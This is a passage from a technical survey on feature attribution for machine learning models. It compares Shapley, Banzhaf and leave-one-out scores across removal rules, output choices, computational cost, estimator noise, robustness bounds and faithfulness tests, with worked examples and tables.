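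*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures how explanations change when an analyst sorts a numerical feature into bins. In one setting with three bins, the SHAP scores typically changed by about 5% of the total attribution. This reordered features in the middle of the ranking, but the top of the ranking never changed. Some explanations changed substantially while the predicted probability stayed almost the same.

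Attributions can also diverge because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to different models and finds that the attributions differ even when the models are accurate. This is expected if columns are redundant, since marginal scores credit whichever copy a model uses.

### Probability, log-odds or decision

After fixing the model, the removal rule and the value, an analyst still has to choose which output to explain. A credit model might compute a score, turn it into a probability of repayment, and approve applicants above a threshold. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, show that the Shapley values for these three outputs can differ in sign and in which feature is most important.

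They study logistic models, where the score is the log-odds, and the closely related probit models. Consider a probit model with score 1 + x1 + x2. Its probability is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the score, and it approves anyone with a score of at least 0. The features are independent and normal with mean 0, and their standard deviations are 2 and 1. Applying Kumar and Chandran's formulas at (−0.1, 0.2) gives these results:

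| Output explained | Average | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output at this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Probability | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Decision (1 = approve) | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 1 |

Feature 1 is slightly below average, so it lowers the score. But it raises the probability and, for the probability, it is also the more important feature. Feature 1 varies a lot, so while its value is unknown, it could be very low, which would reduce the probability sharply, or very high, which would raise it only a little because the probability cannot go above 1. Learning that the value is close to average rules out the very low values, which raises the expected probability by more than the shortfall of 0.1 lowers it.

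The score is additive, but converting it to a probability creates an interaction, as happened with the hazard in the survival models. The decision also jumps at the threshold, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can get very different explanations.

GRANITE's definition excludes this kind of conflict because it holds the behaviour fixed. In practice, the conflict is easy to overlook because two software packages may explain different outputs of the same classifier by default.

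### Whether agreement is evidence of correctness

Most of the data scientists in the 2022 interviews wanted their methods to give consistent insights, and *XALIGN* treats agreement across methods as especially informative. The results above show that how informative agreement is depends on which methods agree.

If a feature's alone score and leave-one-out score are close under marginal removal, its interactions are either small or cancel out. The choice of semivalue hardly matters if they are small, but it can still matter if they cancel out. For example, a pair dividend of 12 and a three-feature dividend of −12 leave the alone and leave-one-out scores equal, but add 2 to the Shapley value and 3 to the Banzhaf value. Agreement between the Shapley and Banzhaf values is little evidence about interactions, because interactions between pairs contribute equally to both, however strong they are.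 If marginal and conditional scores agree, dependence between the features is not affecting that explanation much.

Agreement between methods does not show that their scores answer the user's question. For the earlier model 100·x1 − 99·x2 with two identical columns, every semivalue gives the same marginal scores of 100 and −99, but these would still mislead a user who expects them to reflect realistic changes in the data. The additive counterexamples of Bilodeau and colleagues show the same problem.

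A developer can also control how much the explanations of a model disagree by making agreement part of the training objective, as Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) do in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*. This could be useful if it leads to a model with fewer interactions, since such a model is easier to explain. But once a developer has trained for agreement between two methods, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that either is right.

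Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. All four rows of scores for the running example are correct. The gap of 12 between the alone and leave-one-out scores of features 1, 2 and 3 shows that these features depend on others, while the gap of 0 for feature 4 suggests that it acts alone.

### What a report has to state

Readers can compare two sets of scores only if they know which choices produced them. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for this purpose, on the principle that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They group these assumptions into five choices: the value function, the reference input, the path between reference and input, the distribution of perturbations, and the rule for passing scores through a network.

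Removal-based scores do not need the path or the network rule, which concern gradient methods. The value function, as they use the term, is the game. The five choices do not explicitly include the weighting of coalitions, which is the only difference between the Banzhaf and Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues' four questions include how to treat interactions, but not whether a single prediction is a probability or a log-odds. The conflicts described so far suggest the following list for removal-based scores.

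| A report should state | A conflict that this would explain |
|---|---|
| The model and the exact output or loss | A feature scores −0.1 for the score and 0.12 for the probability |
| The players, including any groups, copied columns or bins | In the model A·B, adding a copy of B raises A's conditional score from 1/2 to 2/3 |
| The removal rule, with its baseline or reference data | In the running example, a baseline of 1 instead of 0 changes feature 3's Shapley value from 4 to 4.67 |
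| The value, or the weights on coalitions | Features 1 to 3 get 3 each under the Banzhaf value and 4 each under the Shapley value |
| For interactions, the index and the largest group size | A feature in a three-way product scores −2 at order two and 0 at order three |
| The algorithm, the number of samples and any random seed | Two runs of the same method give different numbers |

For conditional removal, the "reference data" has to include the model used to estimate the conditional distributions, because a different estimate defines a different game. For causal removal, it has to include the causal graph for the same reason.

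The description "SHAP values of the credit model" leaves most of these choices open. A usable description would be "Shapley values for the log-odds of default, with each column as a player and marginal removal based on 1,000 randomly chosen applicants from 2025." If a second analyst reports different scores, the two analysts can compare their descriptions and change one choice at a time until their scores match.

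## How cost, stability and accuracy tests bear on the choice

Two analysts who make identical choices can still report different scores, because software usually estimates Shapley and Banzhaf values instead of computing them exactly. An exact calculation needs the worth of all 2ᵈ coalitions of d features. With 20 features and a fixed baseline, that means 1,048,576 model calls for one prediction, or 29 hours at a tenth of a second per call. With 30 features, it would take more than three years. Marginal removal multiplies the number of calls by the number of reference rows.

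The Shapley and Banzhaf values need the same table, so neither needs fewer calls when computed from it. Leave-one-out scores for 20 features need only 21 calls. For some models, though, an algorithm can avoid the table by using the model's structure.

### How TreeSHAP avoids the full table

TreeSHAP works on decision trees. One version compares an input with a baseline, and treats each leaf of a tree as a small game. For every feature on the path to a leaf, it checks whether the input's value and the baseline's value pass all the splits on that feature. Let R be the set of features for which only the input's value passes, and L the set for which only the baseline's value passes. A coalition then reaches the leaf exactly when it contains all of R and none of L. (If neither value of some feature passes, no coalition reaches the leaf.)

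Let r and l be the sizes of R and L, and c the leaf's prediction. The leaf contributes these amounts to the scores:

| Value | Each feature in R | Each feature in L |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | c · (r − 1)! · l! / (r + l)! | −c · r! · (l − 1)! / (r + l)! |
| Banzhaf | c / 2^(r+l−1) | −c / 2^(r+l−1) |

Suppose a leaf with prediction 12 requires features 1 and 2 to be present and feature 3 to be absent. It adds 2, 2 and −4 to the three features' Shapley values, and 3, 3 and −3 to their Banzhaf values. Because both values are linear, the algorithm can sum these amounts over all leaves and trees and, for marginal removal, average over reference rows. The work grows with the number of leaves instead of the number of coalitions. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extends the leaf-by-leaf calculation to interaction indices.

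### Which scores are tractable

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) studies which models allow such shortcuts. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the problems marked "hard" below, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

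| Model | Baseline removal | Marginal removal | Conditional removal, dependent features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision tree, or tree ensemble for regression | Tractable | Tractable | Hard |
| Tree ensemble that classifies by majority vote | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The first row shows that the removal rule alone can make a problem hard. Under marginal removal, each reference row contributes separately, so the calculation can be split by row and leaf. Under conditional removal, a coalition's worth is an average over the rows that match the known values. This average divides by the number of matching rows, which changes from coalition to coalition, so the calculation can't be split the same way. If the features are independent, the two rules coincide and the problem is tractable again.

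How hard Shapley values are to compute also depends on which output is explained. For a tree ensemble, they are tractable if the output is the summed score, but hard if it is the class that wins a vote among the trees. These are worst-case results, so individual members of a hard model class may still be easy to explain.

Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025) prove in *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* that, if features are independent, any semivalue that gives weight to the empty coalition is tractable for a class of models exactly when computing the model's average output is tractable. The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the alone score are therefore tractable for the same classes. All three are tractable for linear regression and for the log-odds of a logistic regression, which are linear, but hard for the probability from a logistic regression.

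Leave-one-out gives no weight to the empty coalition. It can be easy to compute where the other three are hard, because it needs only the average output over the values of one feature, with all others fixed.

Where both values are tractable, the Banzhaf value takes fewer steps. It needs two averages of the model's output per feature, while the general method of Barceló and colleagues for semivalues needs 2n. The running example, f(x) = x1·x2·x3 + x4 at (2, 2, 3, 3.5), shows why. Suppose the features are independent with mean 0, and each feature other than feature 1 keeps its value with probability one half. Their average values are then half their present values. Because the model is multilinear, the Banzhaf value of feature 1 is

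f(2, 1, 1.5, 1.75) − f(0, 1, 1.5, 1.75) = 4.75 − 1.75 = 3

The Shapley value averages such differences over all probabilities of keeping a feature, so it needs more of them. With 100 features, using the Banzhaf value instead reduces the number of averages by at most a factor of 100, which helps but does not make an intractable problem tractable.

### Noise from sampled orderings

For a neural network with many features, an analyst has to estimate the Shapley values. The most direct method draws a random ordering of the features, adds them one at a time, records what each contributes, and averages over many orderings. With n features, each ordering takes n + 1 calls to the value function and gives one contribution per feature.

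In the running example with a baseline of 0, feature 1 contributes 12 in a third of the orderings and 0 in the others. Its Shapley value estimated from 100 orderings has a standard error of 0.57. Its true value is 4, only 0.5 more than the 3.5 that feature 4 gets in every run. Feature 1 therefore falls below feature 4 in about one run in five, and at least one of the first three features does so in about three runs in five. Two analysts who use the same method with different random seeds can disagree about which feature matters least.

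Estimated Banzhaf values are about as noisy here. With 100 random coalitions, the standard error for feature 1 is 0.52, and feature 1 comes out above feature 4 in about 15% of runs, although its true score of 3 is lower. (Four features form only sixteen coalitions, so nobody would sample them in practice, but the same calculation applies to a product of three features among fifty.)

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, note that the noise in the estimates falls with the square root of the number of samples. Ten times the precision therefore requires a hundred times as many calls.

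### Regression and stand-in models

Some estimators use each measured worth to estimate the values of all features. Maximum sample reuse, which Wang and Jia introduced for the Banzhaf value, subtracts the mean worth of sampled coalitions without a feature from the mean worth of those with it. But its noise depends on the size of the worths, which are usually much larger than the change in worth from adding one feature.

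Kernel SHAP also uses each measured worth to estimate every feature's score, by fitting its weighted linear model to a sample of coalitions. Leverage SHAP improves on it by sampling coalitions with more influence on the fit more often. If the game is additive, both methods return exact scores once the sample is large enough to determine the fit. The further the game is from additive, the larger their errors tend to be.

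Witter and colleagues combine regression with sampling:

1. Measure the worths of a sample of coalitions.
2. Fit a cheap stand-in model g to them, such as a boosted tree ensemble.
3. Compute the scores of g exactly.
4. Estimate the scores of the error, v − g, from sampled coalitions, and add them to the scores of g.

Because the value is linear, the scores of the stand-in g and of the error v − g add up to the scores of the game v. Noise comes only from the error, so it is small if g fits v well. To keep the estimate unbiased, the method corrects each stand-in with coalitions left out of its fit. The method works for any linear value but not for nonlinear rules such as the least core, so linearity has a practical advantage.

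The table shows average errors on eight datasets, with 40 model calls per feature. The error is the squared distance from the true Shapley values, relative to their squared size.

| Estimator | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Permutation SHAP, which samples orderings | 0.00148 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00088 |
| Linear stand-in with correction | 0.00054 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 |
| Tree stand-in with correction | 0.00014 |

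Taking square roots, the typical error falls from about 4% of the size of the scores to about 1%.

Witter and colleagues also estimated twelve values on the same games, using datasets with at least 30 features and again 40 calls per feature. The next table compares the Shapley and Banzhaf values. WSL, OFA and ARM are earlier estimators that work for many values.

| Estimator | Error for Shapley values | Error for Banzhaf values |
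|---|---|---|
| WSL | 0.0064 | 0.155 |
| OFA | 0.060 | 0.053 |
| ARM | 0.154 | 0.051 |
| Linear stand-in with correction | 0.00032 | 0.00015 |
| Tree stand-in with correction | 0.000089 | 0.000062 |

The choice of estimator affects the error far more than the choice of value. WSL's error is 24 times smaller for the Shapley value than for the Banzhaf value, while ARM's is three times smaller for the Banzhaf value. With the best estimator, the error is about 30% lower for the Banzhaf value than for the Shapley value. The models in this test were random forests, which suit an estimator that uses a tree model as a stand-in, so that estimator's lead may be smaller for neural networks.

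Thies and colleagues extend this method to interactions under the name ProxySHAP. Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, its errors were lower than those of the two best earlier methods, with both small and large budgets. The correction reliably helps for single features, but it can make scores for groups worse. For Shapley interactions among up to k of n features, the bound on the correction's variance grows with n^(k−1) divided by the number of sampled coalitions. With 100 features and groups of three, n^(k−1) is 10,000, so a budget of 2,000 calls is much too small. For Banzhaf interactions, the correction helps even less as the number of features grows. Without the correction, however, the scores describe the stand-in and keep any systematic error it has.

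The estimators described so far choose their coalitions without using the worths already measured. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) lets the choice depend on earlier results. It models the game with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty. At each step, it measures the pair of complementary coalitions that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. It measures in pairs because the Shapley value depends only on the differences between the worths of complementary coalitions. The Banzhaf value has the same property, but the experiments cover only the Shapley value.

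Rundel and colleagues tested ShapleyOG on 15 games with 13 to 111 players, using 256 to 8,192 calls and 30 random seeds. It had the lowest average error at every number of calls, and sometimes needed about half as many calls as the next best method, OddSHAP. Choosing the coalitions takes under a minute for 1,024 calls, and about a quarter of an hour for 8,192 calls in the larger games. That extra time is worthwhile if a model call takes at least a tenth of a second. If a call takes a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP reaches the same accuracy sooner. There is little reason to use 8,192 calls for the smallest games, because that many calls already cover half of all coalitions of 14 players.

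### How far scores can move

Even exact scores can change a lot after a small change to the input or the model. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove limits on this. Suppose the input moves from x to x′, and measure the change in the scores by the square root of the sum of its squares. Then

change in the scores ≤ G · H · (distance from x to x′)

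The factor G depends on the removal rule and H on the value:

- For baseline and marginal removal, G = L, where L is the fastest rate at which the model's output can change.
- For conditional removal, G = L + 2BM. Here B is a limit on the size of the output, and M measures how fast the distribution of the missing features changes with the known ones.
- For the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out, H = 2√d.

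Conditional removal therefore has a weaker guarantee when features are strongly correlated. For two standard normal features, the formula of Lin and colleagues gives M = 0.58 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 5 at 0.99. If L and B are both 1, G is about 2.2 at the lower correlation and 11 at the higher one, compared with 1 for baseline or marginal removal.

For a change in the model, the removal rules rank in the opposite order. The scores then change by at most H times the largest difference between the two models' outputs. This difference is taken over all possible inputs for baseline and marginal removal, but only over realistic inputs for conditional removal. For example, when the two columns are identical, the earlier model 100·x1 − 99·x2 agrees with the model x1 on every real row. The two models therefore have equal conditional scores, although their marginal scores are far apart.

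These bounds do not distinguish the three values, because H is the same for all of them. Lin and colleagues also calculate how much each value can magnify errors in the table of worths, measuring the errors by the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Value | Largest magnification | With 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 2 / 2^(d/2) | 0.06 |
| Shapley | √(2/d) | 0.45 |
| Leave-one-out | √(d + 1) | 3.3 |

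The Banzhaf value has the smallest factor of all semivalues, which is consistent with Wang and Jia's result. The Shapley value has the smallest factor of all random-order values, so it is the most stable choice for an analyst who requires efficiency.

The first row also gives a tighter bound for the Banzhaf value than H = 2√d. If each worth changes by at most ε, the whole table changes by at most 2^(d/2)·ε, so the scores change by at most 2ε, regardless of the number of features. Leave-one-out scores can change by as much as 2√d·ε, which is 20ε with 100 features.

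Stability alone is not enough to recommend a value, since a rule that always returns 0 is perfectly stable. The Banzhaf value is stable because it gives every worth little weight, including the worth of the full input. With ten features, increasing only the full input's worth by 1 raises each Banzhaf value by 1/512, each Shapley value by 1/10 and each leave-one-out score by 1. The Banzhaf value's small response is an advantage if the increase is noise, but a drawback if it is part of the prediction the user wants explained.

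Penalizing large weights during training can also make attributions more stable, as it did for Shapley values under all three removal rules in experiments by Lin and colleagues. The measured changes were often well below the worst-case limits.

### Insertion and deletion tests

Researchers often use a deletion test to check whether scores describe a model well, which compute and stability do not show, because nobody has correct scores for a real network to compare against. As *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) explains, the test removes features from highest score to lowest and records the output after each removal. A small area under the resulting curve counts as a good result. An insertion test, like the inclusion AUC of Li and colleagues, restores the features in the same order, so a large area is better.

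Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of three related measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when the top features are removed, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when only the top features are kept, and should be small. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change.

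The running example shows how these tests can give conflicting results about the Shapley and Banzhaf values. Feature 4 ranks last by Shapley value but first by Banzhaf value.

| Test | Shapley | Banzhaf | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, sum of the four outputs (lower is better) | 10.5 | 12 | Shapley |
| Insertion, sum of the four outputs (higher is better) | 27.5 | 26 | Shapley |
| Comprehensiveness of the top feature (higher is better) | 12 | 3.5 | Shapley |
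| Sufficiency of the top feature (lower is better) | 15.5 | 12 | Banzhaf |
| Infidelity, removing each feature with probability one half (lower is better) | 30 | 45 | Shapley |
| Squared error over all coalitions, with the best constant added (lower is better) | 9.75 | 9 | Banzhaf |

The last two tests measure squared errors over all coalitions, but only the last includes a constant in the linear fit. The Banzhaf value always has the lowest error on the last test, because it is by definition the best linear fit with a constant.

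The best order for the deletion test removes feature 1, then feature 4, then the other two, and its outputs sum to only 3.5. Neither the Shapley nor the Banzhaf value gives this order. A symmetric value gives equal scores to features that play the same part, so it can place feature 4 between such features only through tie-breaking. On the insertion test, the same order scores 22.5, worse than both the Shapley and the Banzhaf rankings.

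### Tests that favour their own removal rule

These tests remove features, so they need a removal rule too. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) point out that feature removal is central both to Shapley explanations and to the tests that evaluate them.

In an additive model, a deletion test favors scores computed with the same baseline as the test. For example, the model x1 + x2 at (3, 5) gives scores of 3 and 5 with a baseline of (0, 0), but 3 and 1 with a baseline of (0, 4). The test removes the highest-scoring feature first, and a lower sum of the outputs after each removal is better. With the first baseline, the sum is 3 if feature 2 is removed first and 5 if feature 1 is, so the first set of scores does better. With the second baseline, the sums are 11 and 9, so the second set does better. This holds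 for any additive model because removing the features with the largest drops first gives the smallest sum.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) notes that a brute-force search could find the order of removing features that gives the best result on a deletion test. That order would itself be a valid explanation, related to occlusion. A deletion test therefore partly measures how closely an explanation matches the definition of importance built into the test.

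The choice of replacement can change which method scores best on real images as well. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024), Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström compared three methods on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, changing only what replaced the missing pixels. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Random noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |
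| Saliency, based on gradients | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation moved from last place to first, while Kernel SHAP moved from second place to last. Both replacements are common in research, so a researcher could pick the one that favours their own method. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking methods over many settings to make this harder.

Unrealistic inputs cause a further problem. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) explains that removing isolated pixels can lower the output even if they carried little information, because the altered picture is unlike the training data. Retraining the model on the altered pictures avoids this, but then the test evaluates a different model.

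*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) compares twelve versions of the test, which differ in whether they retrain the model, which features they remove first and how they fill the gaps. The rankings agreed better when the gaps were filled with noisy estimates from neighbouring pixels instead of a fixed value. More realistic removal can therefore reduce the disagreement, but the analyst still has to decide which question to ask.

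Other evidence also suggests caution. Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues found that the method ranked highest on one measure is often ranked lowest on another. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a deliberately wrong explanation called Fake-CAM can beat leading methods on existing measures. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that a test can penalise a method merely because its scores lead the test to remove a different amount of information.

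### Which comparisons are fair

A fair comparison between the Shapley and Banzhaf values uses the same model, output, players, removal rule and number of model calls for both. It also avoids any measure that one of them optimises by definition.

The estimation errors that Witter and colleagues report come close to this standard. They show that an analyst can estimate both values accurately with the same budget, but they don't show which value describes the model better. The comparison of linear and nonlinear rules by Li and colleagues also keeps the game fixed. It is useful to someone who wants a ranking that raises the output early, though that person could also search for a good order directly. The MNIST comparison cannot help decide between Shapley and Banzhaf values, because it includes only one of them and its result depends on what replaces the removed features.

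Leave-one-out can be the better choice when the model is slow or the other scores are intractable. Noise in the coalitions' worths favours the Banzhaf value. The accuracy tests give no general reason to prefer leave-one-out, the Shapley value or the Banzhaf value, because a reasonable change to a test can reverse its result.

An accuracy test is more useful if it is designed around how people will use the explanation. US lenders, for example, must give the principal reasons when they refuse a loan. Shanklin and colleagues examine a bank's proposed procedure, which chooses a fixed number of reasons by their average baseline Shapley score. Because the notice to the applicant gives only the principal reasons, it makes sense to test a short list instead of a full ranking, but the bank must still defend the choices in its procedure that the form of the notice doesn't settle.
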